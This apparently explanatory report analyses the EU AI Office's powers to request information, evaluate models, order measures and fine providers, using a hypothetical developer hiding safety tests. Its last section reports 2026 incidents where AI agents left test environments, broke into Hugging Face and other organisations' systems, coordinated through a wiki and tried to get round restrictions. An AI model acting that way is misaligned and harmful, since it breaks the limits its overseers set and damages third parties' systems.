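If the Office asks only about hacking tests, it will not learn about a hidden test of whether Tarn 4 can copy itself to an outside server. Asking about every possible danger at once would have the same problems as the vague question. The Office could start with a short request for a list of all safety tests on Tarn 4, with their dates and subjects, and then ask for the logs of those that look important.

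Even if the Office asks a good question, Tarn could falsely reply that it ran only 31 tests, and the Office might have no document that contradicts it. But that would be a specific false statement, which a former employee or a recovered log could disprove years later. If the Office finds the answer insufficient, it can also ask for access to Tarn 4 and test the model itself.

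## Access to the model and the Office's capacity to test it

Even complete test records may leave the AI Office unsure how dangerous a model is, because the developer chose the tests. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Office run its own tests on the model or have independent experts do so. The detailed rules for these evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

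### The two grounds for an evaluation

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation for either of two purposes:

- to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

The Commission can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance, but only after it has requested information under Article 91. Tarn Labs' Model Report would not meet this condition, because Tarn sends it without a request.

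The Act does not define "insufficient". A refusal or a partial answer would clearly qualify. But Tarn might send the logs of all 34 cyber tests and still leave the Office unable to tell whether Tarn's staff tried hard enough to get the best performance out of Tarn 4. The Office could argue that this information is insufficient because complete logs of a weak test do not show what a stronger test would find. Tarn could object that it has supplied everything the Office asked for, but the Office has the better argument, because the article's standard is whether the information is sufficient to assess compliance, not whether the provider cooperated.

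The Commission can investigate systemic risk without first requesting information and, because of the words "in particular", without an alert, but only if the model is already in the systemic-risk class. If Tarn had understated the training computation of a smaller model to keep it out of that class, the Commission would have to either designate the model first, or request information and then test the model for compliance.

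In both cases the Office must consult the AI Board but does not need the Board's approval. The Commission can also request access before it opens formal proceedings against the provider.

The provider will know a test is coming because the Office must request access. Unlike a request for documents, this request must include the Office's reasons as well as its purpose. The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider beforehand about the provider's own tests and safeguards. If an engineer's report led to the evaluation, the Office would have to word its reasons carefully to protect the engineer. Officials could try the public version of Tarn 4 without warning, as any customer can, but that version's safeguards would hide much of what they wanted to measure.

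### What access may include

The Commission requests access through a decision that specifies the technical means, the parts of the model and the deadline. Its procedural rules give examples of the access it may demand, and the table shows what each type could add to a test of Tarn 4.

| Type of access | What evaluators could do with it |
|---|---|
| Application programming interface (API), a connection for other software | Send Tarn 4 thousands of tasks automatically and collect the answers |
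| Internal access | Use versions and tools that Tarn reserves for its staff |
| Source code | Study the software that runs the model and filters its answers |
| Model weights | Train the model further, or run it without Tarn's safeguards |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version runs on Tarn's servers and what other software affects it |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Stop the model in the middle of a task, examine its stored data and change the conditions |

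According to the European Commission, access may include every level that the provider gives its employees, and may go further. If Tarn's engineers can use a version of Tarn 4 that never refuses a request, the Office can ask for that version too. Evaluators need it to learn what a criminal could do after getting around the model's safeguard, because a refusal to write an attack program shows only that the safeguard worked on that occasion.

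An API is the easiest kind of access to provide, but it does not show evaluators which model is answering. A dishonest developer could connect them to a weaker version. Evaluators with access to the weights and servers could check that the file they are testing is identical to the one customers use.

The broadest access also carries the most risk, because anyone who stole a copy of the weights could run the model without safeguards. Access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so Tarn could reasonably argue that a hacking test does not require the Office to take a copy of the weights to Brussels. The evaluators could instead work with the weights on Tarn's servers, which would be safer but would leave Tarn in control of the computers that ran the test.

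### Constraints on the test and logging

Providers must ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. A filter that blocked hacking tasks would break this rule if the Office wanted to measure hacking ability. Terms of use that prohibited such tests would probably break it too. Tarn could still check the evaluators' identities, since this would not affect the results.

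Slow access can ruin a test as well. Suppose the evaluators want to run 200 hacking exercises ten times each, and each attempt takes two hours. The work takes 400 hours, or nearly 17 days, if Tarn lets them run ten attempts at once, but only 40 hours if it allows 100. The Commission can therefore set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (the amount of work it handles in a given time).

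The rules do not set a minimum length for an evaluation, but if a developer offered the Office much less than 20 business days, the Office could cite the Code, which sets that period for outside tests.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's use of the model, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If Tarn could read the evaluators' prompts, it would learn which ability worried the Office, and could then prepare its defence or adjust the model before the evaluators finished.

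With its logs switched off, Tarn would have no record of its own with which to challenge a mistaken result, so the evaluators should keep full records and be ready to show them to Tarn later. Logs also help a company detect the theft of its model, which is a good reason to switch off only those that would reveal the tests. The rules also do not explain how the Office can confirm that logging has stopped. Evaluators with access to the hosting infrastructure could check for themselves, but those using only an API would have to rely on Tarn's word.

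### Choosing the experts

The European Commission has three ways to appoint independent experts:

- It can publish a call for expressions of interest and set up a standing list, from which it may then choose experts without another selection procedure.
- It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel.
- It can buy the work through the EU's procurement procedures.

A standing list would save time, which matters because a model may be out of date before a new selection procedure ends. Appointing panel members would also be quick, but the rules do not appear to prevent the Commission from appointing a member who helped write the alert about the model. Tarn would probably object that this person had already made up their mind.

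Experts must be independent of AI providers. To judge this, the Commission considers whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers their previous evaluations for the Commission, and their contracts with the provider under investigation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. If a testing company finished a contract with Tarn in March 2028 and the Commission wanted to appoint it that October, the Commission would have to take the contract into account, but the rules would not automatically exclude the company.

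This flexibility is useful because organisations often learn to test advanced models by working with the companies that develop them. Excluding all such organisations would leave the Office with less experienced evaluators. But a testing company may not want to offend a past or future customer. Experts must remain independent throughout their appointment, but the rules do not stop them from working for Tarn the day after it ends.

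The experts must also keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their information security before it appoints them.

A provider that objects to an expert may send the Commission reasoned observations, but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also do so if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. Tarn would need strong evidence to have an expert removed, such as an undisclosed consultancy contract with a rival. A complaint that the expert had publicly criticised AI companies would probably fail.

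### What access does not cover

An evaluation can show what a model does during the test, but not what its developer saw earlier. If evaluators find that Tarn 4 can break into a company's network, Tarn may have already discovered this and hidden it, or its own tests may have been too weak to find it. The Office would still need Tarn's logs and messages from before the evaluation to tell which happened, and would have to request them under Article 91.

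If Tarn stored those logs on the same infrastructure as the model, evaluators with access to its servers might be able to reach them. But Article 92 grants access to a model in order to evaluate it, so Tarn could fairly object if evaluators began searching its staff's messages.

The Office may also need access to earlier versions of a model. Suppose Tarn ran its three discarded tests on Tarn 4 before training it to refuse dangerous requests. Repeating the tests on the released model might give a different result. If Tarn's engineers can still use the earlier version, the Office has a good case for asking for it, since access may include everything employees can use. If Tarn has deleted it, the evaluators cannot reproduce the tests exactly.

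The Office may also struggle to access a model that Tarn has not released. Tarn could refuse access to Tarn 5 during its development by relying on the Act's exclusion for research before release, even if the model had caused an incident inside the company.

Articles 91 and 92 do not give the Office a right to question staff in person. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported on 31 July 2026 that the Commission reserved the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. The Office does have that right in cases about AI systems. In a case about a model, it can demand written answers from the company and invite engineers to a structured dialogue, but it cannot compel a particular engineer to attend. This is a serious gap in a concealment case, because an engineer who discarded a test might explain it differently in conversation than in an answer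 that the company's lawyers had edited.

### The stronger powers over AI systems

The Office's inspection powers over AI systems come from the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. *Article 75a* sets out these powers, and the table compares them with the Office's powers in cases about models.

| | Case about a model | Case about an AI system |
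|---|---|---|
| Documents | The provider selects and sends what the Office requests | Officials can also examine and copy records themselves |
| Access to the technology | Article 92 evaluation | The Office can order access and explanations |
| Visits | No right to inspect premises | Remote and on-site inspections |
| Staff | Written answers from the company | Officials can ask staff for explanations during an inspection and record the answers |
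| Preserving evidence | No specific power to order it | The Office can order the company to keep documents and can seal premises |
| Cost of the investigation | No specific right to recover it | The Office can recover all its costs in cases of non-compliance |

The right to examine records would help most in a search for hidden tests. Under Article 91, Tarn's employees search the database and decide which results match the question, whereas during an inspection officials could search it themselves. They could also arrive before anyone had deleted the three results, and could seal the records while they worked.

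If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help the Office and can call in the police. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge can check that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary. The Office can also ask a national authority to carry out the inspection for it.

Officials may enter premises only within the EU. If a company like Tarn had its laboratory in California and a European office of 12 salespeople, they could enter the office but not the laboratory. A remote inspection might reach records stored outside the EU, but Article 75a does not specify how the Office could enforce one against a company that refused to connect its American systems.

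Nor could the Office lawfully invent a suspicion about Tarn's chatbot as a pretext for searching the laboratory's files.

### The people who would run an evaluation

The Office's AI Safety unit, one of six, supervises the most advanced models. It had no permanent head for its first year and a half. Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole Office, ran the unit temporarily until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience. He had worked on telecommunications policy but had no direct experience in AI safety.

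The Office also took a long time to fill the post of lead scientific adviser, whose work includes evaluating general-purpose models. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant when Transformer published *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* in 2025. Verdict reported that by August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford.

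The unit has recruited some respected specialists. Transformer mentions Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

Published estimates of the size of the Office's safety unit in 2026 range from about 35 people to just over 40. Commissioner Virkkunen gave the highest figure in a June reply to a member of the European Parliament. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, she said that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That implies more than 20 technical staff in the unit. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) counted 36 people in the unit on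 28 July, and tportal counted 37 a few days later. The counts may treat vacancies or temporary staff differently.

AP reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The safety unit would have doubled in size if they had all joined it, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times still put the unit at about 40 people in late September. The 38 may have gone to other units, or AP may have mistaken the existing team for new recruits. The Office did have other work to staff. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in November 2025 it planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI systems.

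Much less is public about the Office's funding. According to Uuk, The New York Times found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement of the Act, but Uuk's summary does not give an amount. The Next Web mentions that the Office works with "external evaluators" but does not name them or give the value of their contracts. The Commission would apparently pay for an Article 92 evaluation from its own budget, since Article 92 does not let it charge the provider.

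### Whether the Office has enough staff

On 18 May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups told the Commission in a letter that the Office's resources did not appear to match the scale and complexity of its tasks. The Next Web names Axel Voss, a German conservative, as one of them. Uuk reports that, after the summer's hacking incidents, Voss said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he wanted.

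Outside estimates of the staff the Office needs are about four times the size of its safety unit. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites an AI researcher's estimate that about 35 people at the Office work on the most powerful models, and reports that the work will probably require more than 150. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the campaign group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

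These estimates cover all supervision, not only testing, so they do not show that the Office is unable to carry out even one evaluation. But its current staff would be stretched. If the Office split 40 people equally among the ten or so developers that received the August safety questions, each developer would have about four people, who would also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and write requests for information.

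Virkkunen's June reply is the Commission's clearest public answer on capacity. She was asked, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU had the technical ability to enforce its rules. Besides the staff numbers, Pisonero Hernández describes support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos. Virkkunen also pointed out that from August providers would have to grant access to their models where necessary.

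The Next Web reported that the Office and its external evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. The Commission can now demand that access, and it has promised a blueprint for structured access to advanced models. But the Office also needs people to design the tests and interpret the results, and the power to demand access doesn't provide them.

Outside experts could fill much of the gap, especially on specialised subjects such as biological weapons. The Office's own staff would still have to choose the experts, decide what to test, judge whether the results proved an infringement, and understand the tests well enough to answer a developer that disputed the results. Recruiting such staff is difficult because the EU's pay scales cannot easily compete with salaries at AI companies, according to Dagens PS.

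### Evaluations so far

No Article 92 evaluation was publicly known by 4 December 2026. That day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The statement makes it very unlikely that either company's models had been evaluated by that date. It is weaker evidence about other developers, and Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation. Still, the Commission had sent its first formal requests little more than three months earlier, and it would normally need time to study the replies before it could call them insufficient.

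An evaluation to investigate systemic risk could have started sooner. The civil society groups behind the open letter that Uuk described in November want the Commission to use all its enforcement powers to follow up its requests, starting with evaluations.

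## Corrective measures and fines

A developer does not have to change anything just because an evaluation shows the AI Office that its model is dangerous. The Commission can require changes by ordering corrective measures under Article 93 of the AI Act, and it can impose a fine under Article 101. It can use either power without the other. For example, it could order Tarn Labs to correct its documents without fining it, or fine it for a false answer without finding anything wrong with Tarn 4.

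### What the Commission can order

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". These requests are in effect binding, because the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply.

| Order | When the Commission can use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with the Act | For the duties in Article 53 (documentation, information for other companies, copyright and the training summary) and Article 54 (the representative in the EU) | Tarn must add its three discarded cyber tests to the technical documentation |
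| Reduce a risk | After an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU | Tarn must block requests to attack other people's networks |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Whenever this is necessary and appropriate | Tarn must stop offering Tarn 4 in the EU |

The order to comply does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The legislators may have left it out because risk reduction has its own order. But no specific order covers a missing incident report or a test the developer never ran. If Tarn did not report the attack on the hospital supplier, the Commission would have to request the facts under Article 91 and fine Tarn for breaching Article 55.

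The Commission can use Article 53 to partly close this gap. Technical documentation must include test results, so an order to complete it could reveal hidden results. Such an order would not help if Tarn had avoided running the test.

The AI Office must evaluate a model before it can order the developer to reduce a risk, however good its other evidence is. If an engineer sent the Office logs of Tarn 4 breaking into a company's network, for example, it still could not order Tarn to add a safeguard until it had evaluated the model. It could restrict the model's sale without an evaluation, but a court would probably expect better evidence for such a severe measure.

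The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, not for models. By analogy, withdrawing Tarn 4 would mean no longer supplying it to new customers, and recalling it would also mean disabling it for existing ones. Tarn could do both easily if the model ran only on its own servers. If Tarn had published the weights, nobody could retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

*Article 94*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, gives the provider procedural rights before an order takes effect. These rights come from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which requires authorities to state their exact grounds, explain how to challenge the measure and normally allow at least ten working days for a response. In urgent cases, authorities can act before hearing from the provider, but they must then hear from it as soon as possible.

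### Commitments instead of an order

The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission orders anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during the dialogue to reduce that risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, Tarn might promise to give only vetted customers access to Tarn 4's hacking abilities.

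Accepting commitments from Tarn can reduce a risk much sooner than a long dispute would. It is less suitable when the Office suspects concealment, because officials would be judging the offer by what Tarn had told them about the risk. The commitments must also be measures against a systemic risk, and a promise to answer questions truthfully hardly fits that description. A commitment to let outside evaluators check the safeguard regularly fits better, and the Office could ask Tarn for one.

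It is unclear whether the Commission could fine Tarn just for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 covers failure to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, and Tarn could argue that it had volunteered the measure. The Commission could avoid this argument by reopening the case and fining Tarn for the original infringement.

### Interim measures

The Commission can act faster if waiting could cause serious damage. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's procedural rules, Regulation 2026/1755, it may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs two things:

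- urgency, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects;
- a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears to show one before a full investigation.

A false answer could count as an apparent infringement, but it would not by itself establish urgency. If Tarn hid three failed tests of its billing software, the Commission could not keep Tarn 4 off the market for that reason. If the hidden tests showed that the model could disable a hospital's network, the test records might establish both the apparent infringement and the urgency.

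The regulation sets no maximum length for interim measures. It also provides for them only before proceedings open, so after that the Commission would have to restrict the model under Article 93.

A developer could also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. PPC Land (2026) described the March 2026 draft of the regulation, which already included this power, as procedural and creating no new substantive obligations. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislators had not granted. The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only explains how to do this urgently.

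Article 101 does not list breaching an interim measure as a ground for a fine either. If Tarn ignored an interim measure, the Commission might have to reissue it as an Article 93 order before it could fine Tarn for disobeying.

### From opening a case to a fine

The Commission starts a case that may end in a fine by opening proceedings, but it can order corrective measures before then. According to Bloomberg, the Commission was planning in December 2026 to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

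The Commission must then send the provider its preliminary findings. Tarn can ask to see the Commission's file only after this step. It receives every document that the findings mention, with confidential information removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the rest. Neither Tarn nor these advisers can see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, unless the Commission needs them to prove the infringement.

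Access to the file could expose an informant. The procedural rules allow the Commission to remove confidential information but contain no special provision for an engineer who reported their employer. The Commission would do better to base its findings on logs it requested from Tarn than on the engineer's report.

Tarn has at least 21 days to answer in writing. PPC Land reported that the March draft allowed only 14. If the findings arrived on 12 June 2028, the earliest possible deadline would be 3 July. The answer may be up to 50 pages, with at most 4,700 characters per page. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate.

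Three weeks is not long for a technical dispute. Tarn might want to repeat the Office's hacking exercises to show that the evaluators were wrong, which alone could take most of that time. Tarn can ask for an extension, but the European Commission does not have to consider anything it receives after the deadline. The Commission's rules also require the answer to be correct, complete and not misleading, so a dishonest defence could become another infringement. The rules do not mention an oral hearing.

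If the Commission is not persuaded, it adopts a decision and sets the fine. Article 101 sets no deadline for the decision. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or the Code of Practice. Tarn can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but the court can increase the fine.

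If the Commission decides not to impose a fine, it closes the case. When the case began with a complaint from a downstream company, such as the accounting firm that uses Tarn 4, the Commission must first let that company give its views. The firm may know that the problem still exists.

### Time limits and reopened cases

The five-year limit for imposing a fine runs from the day of the infringement, not from the day the Commission discovers it. A developer that gave a false answer could therefore no longer be fined for it if the Commission took no further step and a former employee revealed the truth six years later.

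The Commission can prevent this by continuing to investigate, because opening proceedings or requesting access to the model restarts the five years, just as a request for information does. For a continuing infringement, such as an incident report that Tarn never sends, the five years start only when the infringement ends. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

The Commission may reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It may also reopen a case if the measures did not work, the provider broke its commitments or the systemic risks changed significantly.

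However, reopening a case does not cancel the time limit for fines. Suppose the Commission took its last step in autumn 2028 and learned of the lie in early 2034. It could reopen the case and, if Tarn 4 was still dangerous, order measures under Article 93, which has no limitation period. But it could no longer fine Tarn for the false answer.

### No daily penalties

A periodic penalty payment is a sum that grows each day until a company obeys. The Commission probably cannot impose one on a model provider, because Article 101(1) gives it the power to impose fines only. The article mentions periodic penalty payments once, in the sentence on how to fix the amount, but does not specify who may impose them, when, or up to what limit. The Commission's procedural rules do suggest that it has this power, since they mention the payments several times when setting the time limits for penalties.

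The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, contains a real power to impose daily penalties. These can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) against the social network X. The references to such penalties in the AI rules may be left over from a model like the DSA.

The lack of daily fines matters most when a developer refuses to answer. If Tarn withheld the logs of its three tests, the Commission could impose a single fine that took the length of the delay into account, then send a new request and fine Tarn again if it still refused. Each fine would need its own preliminary findings and at least 21 days for a reply, and Tarn could continue selling the model during that time.

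### The maximum fine

The European Commission's current text of Article 101 limits a fine to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
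| €2 billion | €60 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 3% |

The fixed amount is much harsher on a small developer, although the Commission would still have to set a proportionate fine. A fast-growing developer could face a higher maximum if the decision came later, because in the X case the Commission used turnover from the financial year before its decision rather than the year of the infringement. If Tarn's turnover doubled every year from €2 billion in 2027, it would reach €16 billion in 2030, and the maximum fine would rise from €60 million to €480 million.

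The limit may apply separately to each infringement, as the Commission has held for fines under the DSA. The Commission could then fine Tarn, which has a turnover of €2 billion, up to €120 million for two false answers.

It is less certain whose turnover counts. In the X case, the Commission counted every business under Elon Musk's control, because the DSA's definition of turnover refers to the Merger Regulation, which adds together the turnover of companies in a group. Article 101 does not refer to that regulation. If Tarn belonged to a group with a turnover of €100 billion, Tarn could argue that only its own turnover counts, making the maximum €60 million, while the Commission could argue for counting the group's, making it €3 billion. The Commission could cite *ILVA* (C-383/23, 2025), in which the Court of Justice applied the wider approach to data protection fines.

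### A higher limit for false information

Most comparable EU laws treat giving false information as a lesser offence and cap the fine at 1% of turnover. Article 99(5) of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) does the same when a company misleads a national authority or a notified body, an organisation that certifies high-risk AI systems.

| Rules | Limit for false information | Limit for breaking the main duties | False information at €20 billion turnover |
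|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model providers | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million | €600 million |
| AI Act, information for national authorities and notified bodies | 1% or €7.5 million | 3% or €15 million for most duties | €200 million |
| DSA | 1% | 6% | €200 million |
| Merger Regulation | 1% | 10% | €200 million |

Under the DSA, a platform that faces a fine of up to 6% for a serious infringement risks at most another 1% if it lies about the infringement once. Under the AI Act, a model provider that hides a breach could double its maximum fine, because the maximum for hiding a breach can be as high as the maximum for the breach itself. The AI Act therefore gives developers a stronger reason to admit breaches, provided that the Commission uses the higher limit in practice.

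Article 99(5) covers false information only if it is supplied "in reply to a request". Article 101 omits these words, which supports the wider reading of its point (b), that the Commission can fine a developer for a false statement it volunteered.

### The fine on X

The Commission has not published guidelines on how it will calculate fines under Article 101. Its fine of €120 million on X in December 2025, the first under the DSA, is a useful guide because the two laws use similar criteria. The fine had three parts:

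- €45 million for "verified" badges that misled users about who ran an account;
- €35 million for an archive of advertisements that was hard to search;
- €40 million for obstructing researchers who wanted access to public data.

X argued that the rules were vague and new, and that it had acted in good faith. The European Commission answered that a large company with legal advice "could not have been unaware" that it was breaking them, but accepted the newness of the law as a reason to reduce the fine. The first developer that the Commission finds in breach of the AI Act can expect a similar reduction, but probably cannot avoid a fine with these arguments.

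The Commission's reasoning about the duties concerning the archive and researchers is the most relevant to concealment. The Commission accepted that these duties were procedural and that breaking them harmed users only indirectly. It still called the infringements serious, because they directly harmed researchers and supervisors and made risks harder to detect. A developer that hid test results could expect the same response, even if its model had not yet harmed anyone.

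The Commission also considered the number of users in the EU (which had exceeded 100 million), the duration of the infringements (at least 27 months), and the money X might have made from them. It found no aggravating circumstances. It did not show how much each factor added to the fine, so another company could not use the decision to calculate its own fine.

Turnover influenced the fine less than the 6% limit might suggest. Officials told Eunews (2025) that the DSA requires proportionate fines, not percentages, and that they had not based the fine on total turnover. The decision did treat the wealth of Musk's businesses as a reason to set a fine large enough to deter. *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) described the fine as lower than expected. *EU hits X with €120 million fine over breaking digital rules* (Ford, 2025) quoted Commissioner Henna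 Virkkunen as saying "we are not here to impose the highest fines".

The Commission asked X for the turnover of all the businesses under Musk's control, but X supplied the figure for only one holding company and withheld the rest. The Commission noted the gap but did not fine X separately for it, concluding that the fines were below the limit in any case. The Commission may prefer to concentrate on its main case even when a company plainly leaves something out.

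The Commission opened the case on 18 December 2023, sent preliminary findings on 12 July 2024 and imposed the fine on 5 December 2025, almost two years after the opening. At that pace, it might fine a developer after customers had already moved on to a newer model.

Proving X's infringements was also easier than proving concealment would be. Fabbri (2026) notes in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that most of the evidence came from checks that outsiders could in principle repeat, such as timing how long the archive took to produce a report. But nobody outside Tarn could repeat the search that finds three missing tests in its database.

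X, its parent company and Musk each challenged the fine in the General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. The court may annul or change the fine. Its judgments could also affect AI developers, especially on whose turnover counts towards a fine and how fully the Commission must explain the amount.

### Whether a fine would deter concealment

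A company that thinks only about money will compare what it gains from hiding a result with what it expects to lose. The expected fine is the probability of detection multiplied by the size of the fine. If Tarn has a 20% chance of a €60 million fine, its expected fine is €12 million.

Suppose that if Tarn had not hidden the three tests, it or the Office would have delayed Tarn 4 by three months while engineers built better safeguards. Tarn earns a profit of €30 million a month from the model, so hiding the tests is worth €90 million. Tarn's turnover is €2 billion. The table uses these invented numbers, with a 20% chance that the Commission detects and proves the concealment.

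| What happens if the Commission proves its case | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A fine of 0.36% of turnover, the share that Sigma-Aldrich paid in its merger case | €7.2 million | €1.4 million |
| The maximum fine for one infringement | €60 million | €12 million |
| The maximum fines for two infringements | €120 million | €24 million |

In each case, the expected loss is far below the gain. Even if Tarn were certain to receive the maximum fine for one infringement, it would still be €30 million better off. But if the hidden tests would have delayed the model by only one month, the gain would be €30 million, and that fine would deter Tarn if the chance of detection were above 50%.

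A fine is only part of what Tarn could lose. The Commission could withdraw Tarn 4 from the market, and customers such as banks and hospitals might stop trusting a company that had lied about safety. Suppose Tarn lost six months of profit, worth €180 million, and another €200 million from departing customers. With two maximum fines, its total loss would be €500 million. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss would be €100 million, slightly more than the gain from launching early.

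Reputation probably matters a great deal to these companies. Fabbri suggests that large platforms arguably worry more about outsiders learning how they work than about relatively small fines. But a fine's effect on reputation depends on publicity, and Article 101 requires the Commission to inform only the AI Board about a fine, "as appropriate". The Commission announced the X fine on the day it imposed it but did not publish the full decision until May 2026, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). A committee of the US House of Representatives had already released the decision in January.

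The threat of withdrawal is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The Commission can order it only if it is necessary at the time, and Tarn may have fixed the fault by then. Officials would also be reluctant to remove the model if many European companies depended on it.

American developers may expect their government to defend them too. Ford reported that before the X fine, the US commerce secretary pressed the EU to reconsider its digital rules in return for lower steel duties. The Commission fined X anyway, but a company deciding whether to hide a result might still count on US pressure to keep its own fine low.

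The Commission cannot raise the 3% limit, but it can make detection more likely. Given the €500 million loss, concealment is no longer profitable once the chance of detection exceeds 18%. The Commission could raise that chance cheaply by asking every leading developer for a complete list of its safety tests, including those it discarded.

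## The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems while each company was testing its own models. These incidents are the first real test of the AI Office's powers. By 4 December the Commission had questioned both companies, but it had not announced formal proceedings or found that either had broken the AI Act.

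### What happened during the tests

OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* puts the number of agents at more than 700. OpenAI called the episode an unprecedented security incident, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

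Anthropic announced days later that three versions of its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice* reports that Anthropic found these cases by reviewing more than 141,000 tests. Anthropic said that Claude had not escaped or deliberately tried to. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. On this account, the cause was human error in setting up the test, whereas OpenAI's agents got past barriers the company had expected to hold.

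Two other OpenAI incidents attracted less attention at first. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to get around their restrictions, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI models also left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

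Other developers had similar problems. Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has also mentioned incidents at Meta and at independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The formal proceedings that Bloomberg expects would concern only OpenAI and Anthropic.

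### What the AI Office learned, and from whom

According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the Hugging Face and Claude incidents before the public knew, but a Commission official left open on 31 July whether a more formal follow-up would be needed.

The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had also filed an incident report about the German wiki, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* treats the date as the central question, because OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. The Act requires a developer to tell the AI Office, not the public, so those weeks of public silence would not in themselves break it. If the wiki case was a serious incident, the Commission would need to compare the date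 of the report with the date OpenAI's staff understood what had happened.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report about the RubyGems incident, adding that the Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). Euractiv and Soares both say that EU rules required a report. That may be right, but Euractiv also points out that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

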